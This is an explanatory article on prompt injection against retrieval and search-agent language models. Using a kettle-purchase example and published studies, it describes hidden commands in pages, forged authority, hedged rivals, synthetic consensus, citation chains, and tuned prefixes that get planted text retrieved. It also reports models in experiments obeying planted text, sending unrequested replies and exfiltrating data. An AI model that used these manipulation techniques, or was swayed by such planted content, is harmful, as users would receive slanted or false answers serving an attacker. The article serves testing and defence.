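# Prompt injection through the style and rhetoric of retrieved text

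## How retrieved text shapes a language model's answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its knowledge stops at its training data, so an assistant that answers questions about prices, company documents or the news usually looks something up first and writes from what it finds. Anyone who can get a page into that lookup gains some influence over the answer. Security researchers call the abuse of this influence prompt injection, and its familiar form is a page containing a hidden instruction to the model. A page can also influence the answer without giving instructions, through a confident tone, doubts about a competitor, an official look, or the apparent agreement of several other pages. This kind of manipulation is harder to distinguish from legitimate writing than a hidden instruction is, because honest writers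 use the same devices.

### From question to answer

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant which of two equally priced electric kettles to buy, the Alder or the Birch. Honest test pages on the web report that the Birch boils a litre in 2 minutes 50 seconds and the Alder in 3 minutes 20, and that the Alder is a little quieter. An assistant that reads those pages will probably recommend the Birch and mention that the Alder is quieter.

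The system searches for passages relevant to the question, ranks them, and copies the top few into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes. The model then uses all of this text to produce a single answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned each passage into a list of numbers, another did the same for the question, and the system ranked passages by how well the two lists matched. It then joined each of the top passages (five or ten during training) to the question and fed the result to BART-large, a text generator with 400 million parameters.

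When a retrieval system cuts a document into pieces, a 100-word passage can reach the model without the byline, the advertising notice, or the caveat two paragraphs further down.

In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted sum over the fetched passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the passage's relevance to the question, and the second is the probability that the generator gives to the answer after reading only that passage. Three passages that favour the Alder kettle add three terms to the sum, whether or not three different people wrote them. Because the generator reads each passage separately, a sneer at the Birch kettle on one page cannot change how it reads the Birch's test results on another.

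Later systems commonly gave up that separation. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes the usual method as searching for relevant fragments and pasting them all into one prompt with the user's question. The model then processes the passages together, with no explicit weight for how much each should count. It determines their influence as it predicts the next token, and a passage's tone and apparent authority can affect the result.

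Willison also points out a weakness in ranking by similarity. Unlike a keyword search, which can come back empty, a similarity search always returns the nearest passages, however distant they are from the query. A planted page about an obscure product may therefore face little competition.

The model's own memory still affects the answer. When none of the fetched passages contained the right answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8 percent of the questions in one standard test set correctly. A planted page about a well-known fact therefore competes with what the model learned in training, but the model presumably learned very little about a kettle that came out last month. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the document index updates the system's knowledge without retraining. They rightly count this as an advantage, but an attacker uses the same property.

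Many current systems search more than once. A search agent issues its own searches, reads the results and chooses when to stop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) models such an agent with three actions: search, which returns a ranked list; fetch, which returns the content of one page; and stop. The agent picks each action in the light of the question and everything it has read so far. *SafeSearch* (2025), a project that tests search agents for safety, compares three designs:

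- a fixed workflow that sends the user's exact words to Google and passes the results to the model;
- a model that writes its own queries, up to a set budget;
- a "deep research" loop that splits the question into parts, searches on each, and then reflects on whether to search again.

A planted page can affect only the answer in the fixed workflow, but in the other two it can also affect the next query. If an early page treats quietness as the thing that matters in a kettle, the agent may then search for quiet kettles, and every later page, however honest, will be about a feature that favors the Alder. Further searches might equally turn up pages that correct the first one. Testing is needed to find out which happens more often.

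### One stream of text

A language model reads the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the fetched pages and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens. Labels in the sequence mark where each part is supposed to come from. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the label for web pages marks "outside content which should be incorporated, but never obeyed".

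Only training enforces the rule that a language model should treat retrieved text as data, not instructions. A database, by contrast, can receive its command and the accompanying data separately, so whatever a stranger types into a form stays data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation. Inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict from the text so far, so David C doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely.

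Ye and colleagues tested how much models rely on labels to tell who is speaking. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under each of five labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The passages of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85 percent for "this is my reasoning" with correct labels, 83 percent with every label removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's. The text's style was enough to determine who seemed to be speaking, and the labels made almost no difference.

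That finding is about who appears to be speaking. It raises the question of whether a model also treats a claim as *true* based on how it sounds, but doesn't answer it.

### Orders planted in pages

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that reaches a model through material it reads. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed into the chat window. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications of their own. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a page, email or document that the system is likely to fetch. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve the application.

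Retrieved text can change a chatbot's persona by accident. Willison describes a developer who built a RAG demonstration on the documentation for Willison's software and asked it for the meaning of life. The closest matching passage was a usage example in which a model plays a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil and mentioned snacks.

Greshake and colleagues already listed "manipulated content" among the threats, including wrong summaries, hidden sources and undisclosed advertising. They also saw the chatbot run follow-up searches for evidence to support what the planted text had told it. But in their scheme, the distortion still comes from a planted prompt that instructs the model to mislead the user, rather than from text that misleads the model itself.

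### Steering without an order

Retrieved text can sometimes sway a model's answer without containing instructions. In December 2024 The Guardian tested ChatGPT Search with three versions of a fake review page, according to Search Engine Journal. A control page produced a normal answer. A page with hidden instructions to be favourable produced a favourable answer, and so did a page with hidden favourable reviews but no instructions. This was more a demonstration than a measurement, and because the hidden reviews added new content as well as a new tone, we can't tell which of the two changed the answer.

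According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, in which the attacker sounds routine and entitled to what they ask for. In one example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, an email written as ordinary office follow-up worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. That email still contained a request, but text written in the same manner without one would be instruction-free manipulation. OpenAI concedes that filtering out fully developed attacks is as difficult as detecting a lie or misinformation, which is very hard and often has to be done without the necessary context.

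In the kettle example, suppose the maker of the Alder wants the assistant to recommend it and can add one page to those the assistant reads (three in the last version below). Each of the four versions of that page uses a different method.

| Planted version | What the page holds | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | An ordinary product page, plus text invisible to shoppers that tells any AI reader to recommend the Alder | Replace the task: the model stops comparing kettles and does as the page says |
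| Authoritative tone | The true test figures, written up with the flat certainty of a laboratory report that treats the Alder as the professional's choice | Raise the credit that the model gives to this page's verdict |
| Hedged rival | The same true figures, with the Alder's stated as fact and the Birch's as something that early tests may suggest | Make the evidence for the Birch look weaker than it is |
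| One of three agreeing reviews | A plain review that prefers the Alder; the same person wrote two more, under other names on other sites | Make one opinion look like three independent ones |

Only the hidden command breaks the rule that Ye and colleagues describe. The other three take effect when the model incorporates them into its answer, as it is meant to do. So a model that never confused its labels and never obeyed a web page would still be vulnerable to all three.

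The four pages are also hard to fault when read one at a time. Every figure on the authoritative page and the hedged page is correct. An honest reviewer could have written every sentence of the agreeing review, which is deceptive only in relation to two other pages that a checker may never open. I think the hedged page is the most awkward of the four in any such test, because hedging is sometimes right. If the Birch's boiling time came from one early trial, a careful model *should* give it less weight. The manipulation is a mismatch between the wording and the evidence behind it, which can't be detected from the wording alone.

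The command has worked if the assistant recommends the Alder. The hedged page may have worked even if the assistant still names the Birch, as long as the answer changes from "buy the Birch" to "it's close". A tester can detect that change only by comparing the answer with the one the system gives without the planted page.

Sources differ on whether any of this counts as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its "malicious instructions", which would exclude three of the four kettle pages. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists similar conduct under attacks on evidence, alongside poisoned document collections, and includes the use of fabricated rationales to steer a model towards a viewpoint. A tester who searches for earlier work under only one of these headings will miss much of it.

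### The place of framing in "AI Agent Traps"

The idea has its own class in *AI Agent Traps*, a security taxonomy from Google DeepMind that Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues posted to the preprint site SSRN in March 2026. The taxonomy sorts hostile web content by the part of an agent it targets. Content injection traps target perception, mostly through text that machines read and people don't see. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning. Cognitive state traps target memory and stored knowledge, behavioural control traps target action, systemic traps target groups of agents, and human-in-the-loop traps target the person supervising.

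Semantic manipulation, in their definition, corrupts reasoning without overt commands. Of its three types, only "biased phrasing, framing and contextual priming" fits the kettle pages well. Another type covers malicious instructions disguised as a security exercise or teaching material, which is an odd inclusion in a class defined by the absence of overt commands. The third covers stories about a model's personality that the model later retrieves through search.

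The hidden command about the Alder is clearly content injection, and the authoritative and hedged pages are examples of biased phrasing. The three reviews don't clearly fit any class. Franklin and colleagues list "Sybil attacks", in which one actor runs many false identities, but they mean fake agents that sway a group decision. Their "RAG knowledge poisoning" covers fabricated statements in a document store, but a duplicate review may contain no fabricated statements. They acknowledge that the classes overlap.

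The case for the framing class rests partly on an analogy with human judgment. Franklin and colleagues take the framing effect from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 work on people, and explain that the trap exploits the same susceptibility in models. Their example is a page that calls a product "the industry-standard solution". They argue that such phrases skew the statistics of the context, and that a summary written from that context will tend to inherit the skew. This is plausible, given how next-token prediction works, but they cite no experiment in which anyone planted the phrase and measured the effect on the summary.

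The rest does rest on experiments, which they cite from other researchers:

- Shafiei and colleagues (2025) gave models logically equivalent maths problems phrased with "more", "less" or "equal", and the word pushed the answers in its own direction.
- Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the named author of a text, and models' evaluations of it changed.
- Lou and Sun (2026) found anchoring, in which an early and even arbitrary piece of information pulls later judgments towards it.
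- Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models use relevant information better at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle.
- Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries on a budget, and the baskets became less nutritious.

Together, these five experiments make it hard to believe that models respond only to the content of what they read. The one on named authors is most relevant to pages that borrow authority, and the one on groceries does end in a purchase. But as Franklin and colleagues describe them, none of the five planted a page in a retrieval system, where it would have to be found and then share the context with pages that contradict it. An effect that is clear when a model reads one text alone could disappear when the model also reads three honest kettle tests, or it could remain just as strong, and these experiments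 don't show which would happen.

Press coverage made the evidence sound more settled than the paper does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin's remark on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. According to the paper, the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes are more theoretical, and many of its categories still lack standard benchmarks, so nobody knows how well deployed agents would resist such attacks.

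## How influence without instructions differs from a hidden command

A tester can check whether a planted page relies on instructions by deleting every sentence that addresses the model or asks for an action, leaving the rest unchanged, and asking the same question again. If the answer returns to what it was before the page was planted, the attack depended on the deleted sentences. If the model still gives the answer the attacker wanted, the remaining text is enough to manipulate it without instructions.

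Suppose a page about the Alder kettle contains a hidden command to recommend it, and also hedges the boiling time of a rival, the Birch, as something "early tests may suggest." If the assistant recommends the Alder, nobody can tell from that one answer whether the command or the hedging was responsible. Because answers vary between runs, the tester asks the question many times with no planted page, with the full page, and with the page minus its command. If the Alder wins 10 percent of runs with no planted page, 50 percent with the page minus its command, and 80 percent with the full page, then the hedging alone raises its share by 40 points and the command adds another 30. A fourth version, with the command but neutral wording about the Birch, would measure the command's effect alone.

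Grammar is a poor guide to which sentences to delete. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, point out that an imperative may only tell the reader how to interpret a number, and that a writer can set a goal without using an imperative. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use test emails in which the sender writes that an automated reply from the recipient's assistant would be fine. That clause should be deleted because it works as a request, even though it is phrased as a statement.

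Recommendations addressed to human readers are a borderline case. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted fake reviews among genuine ones on pages about travel services such as diving centres and taxi drivers. Each review reported an invented safety hazard at the legitimate firms, presented the attacker's listing as the better option, and closed by recommending it. The reviews never addressed a model, but the test, applied strictly, would still delete the closing recommendation. Zendel and colleagues didn't try the reviews without it. They did try reviews that praised the attacker's listing and mentioned no hazard, and models chose the listing on 6.8 percent of queries, compared with 60.4 percent when the reviews included the hazard. So the recommendation does little by itself. It might still matter in combination with the hazard, since a model that has ruled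 out the honest firms has to choose another one.

### What the attacker needs and what goes wrong

To work, a hidden command must reach the model and override the user's request. It needs no evidence and barely depends on the page's topic, so almost the same sentence could be used in a page about kettles or tax. A page that tries to influence the model without commands must appear to help answer the user's question. Its author must guess roughly what people will ask, write something plausible about it, and influence the answer more than any honest pages the system also retrieves.

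That extra work can still be small. The attacker in *Voluntary Servitude* only needs to be able to post comments and know what type of service the target sells, and one set of reviews works for every question about that type of service. But the attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews on each test page, and reaching that share on a busy site would take some effort.

The two methods also corrupt different parts of the model's work. A command changes what the model is trying to do, while a false or slanted claim changes what the model takes to be the case as it carries on with the user's task. Zhang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, separate these influences with a refund dispute. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer can put any of the following into the evidence that an AI agent will read:

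- an order to refund the larger sum;
- a false policy that adds the cost of repair to refunds for damaged items;
- a warning that a smaller refund will make the bank reverse the whole payment;
- a claim that the system can't process a smaller refund;
- a claim that the $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance;
- a flat statement that the authorised total is $1,074.99.

Each one leads to the same wrong payment if the agent accepts it. The agent stays on its task and uses the same refund tool it would need for an honest resolution.

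Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of this sort, with 1,343 planted texts that each used one of the six approaches. They ran them on DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no defence in place, orders succeeded 15.0 percent of the time on average. False rules did better (21.2 percent), as did claims about what the system allows (19.0) and false statements of fact (18.6). Warnings about consequences (13.7) and reinterpretations of a number (12.4) did slightly worse. Whether a claim works better than an order therefore depends partly on what the claim is about.

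Software can search for a command. Zendel and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages, some 70 percent of them in markup that people never see. Nobody could count misleading reviews this way, because their text may contain nothing unusual. Zendel and colleagues put their planted reviews through two commercial detectors. One flagged 46 percent of the reviews that contained commands and none of those that described a hazard. The stricter one flagged 84 percent of the reviews with commands and 22 percent of those describing a hazard, but also 8 percent of the genuine reviews.

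A person who found the hidden command would object at once, since there is no innocent reason to hide an order to somebody else's software. The same person would probably read the hazard review as one customer's bad experience, and might well believe it. Although the review could mislead people directly, someone on the review page can see that one stranger made the allegation and can look at what the others wrote. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) note in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* that an AI's synthesised answer can obscure where a claim came from and how much weight it deserves, so that an interested party's claim reads as the assistant's own judgment.

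### Why a rule against obeying data does not cover evidence

Developers defend against planted commands by training the model to disregard orders in retrieved text, by marking that text, or both. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ranks the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in third-party content. The rule that a model may use retrieved text but not obey it is part of this ranking.

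That rule stops the hidden command about the Alder. It doesn't stop the slanted kettle pages, because they contain evidence, and a search assistant that ignored evidence would be useless.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is stated openly and may be legitimate. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and separating instructions from data doesn't help determine that. Blocking all influence from the email would protect a system from a false approval but would also make it ignore a real one.

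They then tested Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injections. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Half the emails claimed that a policy or an earlier agreement had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other half were identical except that a neutral clause replaced the claim. The extra training made unrequested replies more common. The ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones, while SecAlign replied to 88.2 and 85.1 percent.

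Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed only the familiar syntax of attacks, or that it may have been based on the assumption that no outside action is ever right, which conflicted with a system prompt that allowed some. Claiming authority added only about four points for Llama and three for SecAlign, so most of the failure came from a general readiness to send replies. The experiment is good evidence that training against commands doesn't teach a model to judge claims, but much weaker evidence that a false claim of authority persuades it.

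Marking retrieved text had a similarly uneven effect in the Amazon tests. Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around whatever a tool returns, lowered the success rate of injected commands from 15.0 to 12.7 percent, but the rate for false statements of fact went from 18.6 to 18.9 percent. A stronger defence used a separate model call to find and remove text that conflicted with the user's request. With it, commands succeeded 2.4 percent of the time and false statements of fact 12.1 percent.

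Some detectors can't catch a false claim even in principle. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes one, DataSentinel, which gives a model an instruction and flags incoming text that diverts the model from it. A false claim that contains no instruction doesn't divert the model, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it.

Retrieved text doesn't always sway a model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* also cites a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments stating that some code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. A plausible reason is that a code reviewer can check the code directly.

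The Amazon results fit that explanation. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted a planted text, they cited the source the user had named as decisive in about 99 percent of cases. Every case in that benchmark names such a source. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always supply a false context that would justify the action if true. Their argument is strongest when the model can't check the context. For example, someone who asks a search assistant about kettles doesn't usually say which website to treat as decisive.

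### Commands and claims in the same experiment

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) makes the broadest direct comparison so far. Its test framework, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI answers will include them. The framework has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question has a reference answer and a fictional product or service that the attacker wants the agent to recommend.

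The agent chooses its own searches, but a program between the agent and the search engine returns stored copies of real Google results, with some entries replaced by planted ones. The first search always returns planted material, so the experiment measures only what happens after the attacker's material has reached the search rankings. Follow-up searches that are far enough from the topic go to the live web and return results with no planted entries. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judges whether the final answer recommends the attacker's product.

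Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, running every question once without planted content and once under each of six attack conditions. This gave 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. Without planted content, no model recommended the attacker's product.

| What the attacker planted | Search results replaced | Average success, 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| A command, hidden in the code of a page that looks harmless | 1 | 0.3% |
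| Pseudo-evidence for the product, hidden in the same places | 1 | 2.4% |
| A search snippet that makes the claim, on a page that doesn't | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority: one source that looks institutional or expert | 1 | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus: three kinds of source that agree and don't cite one another | 3 | 24.8% |
| Authority plus citation chain: an authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% |

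The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in 264 attacks, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it twice, and Gemini-3-Flash recommended it 83 times (31.4 percent). Across all models, the citation chain succeeded more often in consumer technology cases (65.7 percent) than in finance cases (18.2 percent).

The top and bottom rows of the table differ in wording, visibility, number of sources and the sources' apparent standing, so the roughly hundredfold difference in the last column doesn't show that persuasion works that much better than orders. The hidden command sits in text that a browser doesn't display, while the forged authority's claim appears openly in both the snippet and the page. The citation chain also takes up three of the ten results, and the number of agreeing sources has its own effect.

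Only the first two rows isolate the effect of wording. Both use the same visible page and hiding places, but the planted text in one gives the agent an order, while in the other it describes the product in the third person as if reporting evidence. On Gemini-3-Flash, the command succeeded in 2.3 percent of cases and the pseudo-evidence in 18.2 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's vulnerability depends more on whether it treats the text as evidence than on how the text is hidden.

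With 44 questions, those percentages mean one success versus eight. Across all 13 models, the totals are two and 14, and eight of the 14 come from Gemini-3-Flash. On eight of the models, neither version ever worked. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but the evidence for a general effect comes mostly from one model.

GPT-5.4-mini drafted all of the planted pages, which may also have confounded the results. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample, and at most one result changed. But they ran this check on GPT-5.4-mini, which had already resisted almost all of the attacks, so the check was unlikely to reveal a problem.

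A second comparison with the carrier held constant, by Caville and colleagues, had a similar result. They saved the web pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had found for questions such as the top five restaurants in a city, edited one page, and gave the model the same set again in the same order. An attacking model had up to 20 attempts to move a chosen business to first place. It succeeded in 10 of 12 trials when its edits to the visible text were claims, such as an editorial verdict or a ready-made ranking, and in 2 of 12 when they were orders about how to rank the businesses.

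Claims averaged 0.958 and orders 0.208 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise in rank. The gap was narrower when the text was in link and image attributes (0.562 against 0.146), and narrower still when it was also encoded (0.500 against 0.375). These results come from a small sample, covering four contexts and one company's models.

In *Voluntary Servitude*, by contrast, commands worked slightly better than claims. Reviews claiming a hazard succeeded on 60.4 percent of queries, and reviews with a command in the same positions succeeded on 66.0 percent, far above the 0.3 percent for commands in SearchGEO. Differences in set-up could explain the gap between the two papers. Zendel and colleagues put the commands in visible reviews, filled a quarter of a single page with them, and adapted commands that earlier researchers had designed to promote products. Many of their models were also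 small or cheap, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters.

The headline figures safely support only the conclusion that claims worked at least about as well as commands in all three comparisons, and much better in two. How well commands work depends heavily on the model and on where the command appears.

### Orders in persuasive wrapping

Many real attacks combine the two methods by giving an order and a reason to comply with it. An order alone is now much less effective against strong models. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade student essays and research papers that contained instructions to award full marks. In about 40,000 trials, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On the older and smaller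 GPT-4o mini, they raised scores by nearly 20 points.

A long injected paragraph that claimed absolute authority over all earlier instructions had more than twice the effect of a single sentence on the three stronger models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro mostly resisted, but it gave more than 10 extra points when the long version appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. The long version was also more detailed and repetitive, so the extra effect can't be attributed to its claim of authority alone. The models rarely mentioned the injections they found, and the stronger ones did so in 1.4 percent of trials. If a grader doesn't mention an injection, a teacher still can't tell much about whether the paper contained one.

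Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the framing of a planted order while keeping the demanded action the same. The order typically asked GPT-4o mini, working as an agent with tools such as email and file search, to send data to an outsider. Rashidi tested each framing in 20 scenarios. A plain order succeeded in 5, one presented as helpful to the user in 11, one with urgent official language in 12, and one that first assigned the model a new role in 15.

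Rashidi tested each framing against the official one and found no significant difference, though the plain order came close (p = 0.054). The largest gap was between the plain order and the new role, which Rashidi didn't compare. Fisher's exact test on 5 and 15 successes out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.004, so framing very probably did matter for this model.

It is less clear whether tone mattered, because the orders also differed in what they required. The plain order added an action to the user's task, while the order with a new role made the action a condition of answering the user at all. A model can follow a compatible order and still complete the user's task, but it can't do both if the order is to abandon that task. If a calm, compatible order succeeds more often than an aggressive order to abandon the task, tone may not be the reason. A fair test of tone keeps both the action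 and its relation to the user's task fixed.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of Rashidi's orders, all of which used the official framing. But when the order was in the first tool's output, the model called no tool in 9 of the 20 scenarios and so never read the order. Only the other 11 of those scenarios can be counted as evidence of resistance.

In all these mixed cases, removing the orders would leave very little. The office-style email that OpenAI gives as an example of prompt injection also assured the assistant that it had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. Without the request to retrieve and submit them, that assurance would authorise nothing. The persuasion in such cases only affects whether the model obeys the order. The hazard reviews, by contrast, would give the model a reason to avoid the honest firms even without an order.

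### Whether to call it prompt injection

Some researchers, like OpenAI, define prompt injection narrowly, excluding manipulation that contains no instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines the attack as getting a model to follow instructions embedded in outside content. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) also starts from embedded instructions, and attributes the failure to content influencing the agent as though it had the authority to give orders.

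Zhang and colleagues keep the idea of authority but don't require an instruction. They define an injection as planted content that is meant to influence a decision its source has no right to determine. The buyer's false refund total qualifies because the user had said that the order record decides the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie about damage would be misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and drop the focus on instructions altogether. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it may be shared. On this view, an injection is content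 that makes an agent violate those norms, for example by misrepresenting who approved a request.

Other work classifies the same conduct as poisoning. Zendel and colleagues review earlier studies of planted claims as retrieval poisoning, separately from injection. Chen and colleagues reserve "RAG poisoning" for documents that an attacker inserts into a stored collection, and describe their own subject as manipulation of the evidence layer. The term "data poisoning" can also confuse readers because it often refers to corrupting a model's training data, which none of these attacks does. OpenAI sees little need for a separate class. It treats injections that use social engineering as it would treat attempts to deceive a human employee, and tries to limit the damage that a deceived agent can do.

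The authority test is the most useful of these definitions for a company's internal agents, where someone can specify which record is authoritative for each question. It is much less useful in the kettle example, where the user named no decisive source, any review site is entitled to an opinion, and the maker of the Alder is entitled to praise it. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark and say that they may or may not be prompt injection.

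The choice of name affects what people test and what they think a test has covered. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries for prompt injection and misinformation in its list for language models. A security team responsible for prompt injection may never test a model on a page of false reviews, and a team working on factual accuracy may never consider that someone wrote the errors on purpose.

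Claims about defences are ambiguous in the same way. If "prompt injection" covers only orders, a supplier could truthfully say that the text-removing defence in the Amazon tests cuts it to 2.4 percent. A customer who thought the term also covered false statements of fact would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

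## Setting up a test: the attacker, retrieval and the measure of success

A 40 percent attack success rate could describe a serious weakness or an almost harmless one, depending on what the attacker could change, what counted as success, and whether the system had to retrieve the planted text or the tester gave it to the model directly. Published tests differ on all three points, so a tester should settle them before writing any planted text.

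### What the attacker can change

In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker roughly the power that anyone has to publish a new page and hope that a search engine picks it up. The attacker could not control search rankings, use real government or university sites, or see the agent's instructions. But the first search always returned planted material, so the results don't show how often a search would return a real attacker's page.

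Some attackers can change a document that the system already holds, as when a seller rewrites a product listing or an employee edits a company wiki. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, took product descriptions from an Amazon shopping dataset, added the attacker's text to one of them, and let the system index the altered version. The original document already has a place in the ranking but can lose it, because the edit changes how well the document matches the question. Other attackers can add a document to a private collection without being able to read the rest of it, as when an outsider sends an email to someone's mailbox.

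Testers routinely swap one stored search result for another because the swap is easy to make and repeat. Few attackers could do the same, since they would have to control the search tool or its connection to the model, so testers should say that the swap stands in for successfully getting a page into the results. The swap can also bias the test slightly. About 30 percent of the honest results that Chen and colleagues had saved contained only a search snippet, because of paywalls and blocked downloads, so a planted page with its full text may have looked better supported than it would on the live web.

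The attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each version of a page succeeds 10 percent of the time, an attacker who tries 20 independent versions has an 88 percent chance that at least one works. A test that reports the best of 20 therefore assumes an attacker who can make 20 attempts and see the results.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker's aim determines what the tester should count, as the kettle example shows.

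| Aim | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer | The assistant says that the Alder boils a litre in 2 minutes 30, when honest tests found 3 minutes 20 | Answers that assert the false figure |
| A recommendation | The assistant tells the user to buy the Alder | Answers that recommend it, not answers that only mention it |
| A shifted opinion | Asked whether quietness matters more than speed, the assistant leans further towards quietness | Distance moved on a fixed scale, compared with the answer given without planted text |
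| A true claim doubted | The assistant says that nobody really knows how fast the Birch boils | Loss of correct, confident answers, including refusals to answer |

Studies define a recommendation in different ways. Yin and colleagues asked their system for three products and counted a success if the attacker's product was among them. Chen and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the answer recommended the product. An answer that put the Alder third, after two better kettles, would pass Yin and colleagues' test but might well fail Chen and colleagues' test.

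Creating doubt is the easiest of the attacker's aims to overlook. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, but the attack also supplies a false replacement, and the success rate counts only the replacement. An attacker who just wants shoppers to distrust the Birch's boiling time doesn't need a replacement, because an answer saying that the tests disagree is enough.

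### Retrieval and influence as separate conditions

A planted page has to reach the model, and then it has to change the answer. The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(the text reaches the model) × P(the answer changes as intended, given that the text reached the model)

If the system retrieves the planted page for 30 percent of questions, and the page sways 40 percent of answers when it is in the model's context, the attack succeeds on 12 percent of questions. A tester who puts the page into the context by hand will report 40 percent. That is a good estimate of the page's influence once retrieved, but it overstates how often users would get a bad answer.

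The probability that a planted page persuades the system has to be measured on the questions for which the system would retrieve that page. A system retrieves a planted page most easily when there are few honest pages on the subject, and the page is probably also more persuasive then because less contradicts it. Suppose that a page placed by hand succeeds on 40 percent of all 1,000 questions, but on 60 percent of the 300 for which the system would have retrieved it. The true overall rate is 30 percent times 60 percent, or 18 percent. Using the 40 percent figure would give 12 percent.

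A tester can measure influence alone by saving the retrieved sources and replaying them. *CITECHOICE* (2026) replays fixed snapshots with a generic instruction like one a search product might use. It never tells the model that anyone is comparing documents. A model told about the comparison might examine its sources more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

### Tests that assume retrieval

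*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) argues that most tests of indirect prompt injection skip the hardest step, which is getting the system to retrieve the planted text. Some earlier testers planted a command in the latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. Others required the user's question to contain special trigger words. Chang and colleagues planted a command in 11 standard document collections, holding from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and asked 100 ordinary questions of each. The command never appeared among the five documents the system retrieved for each question.

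The zero is not very surprising, because the command told the model to answer "yes" to anything and had nothing to do with the questions. Chang and colleagues also tested the command with a short prefix, tuned by a search program to bring the text closer to the question in the retriever's numerical space. With the prefix, the same command reached the top five almost every time on most collections. The tuning cost as little as 21 cents per question. The zero therefore applies to an attacker who makes no effort to get the command retrieved.

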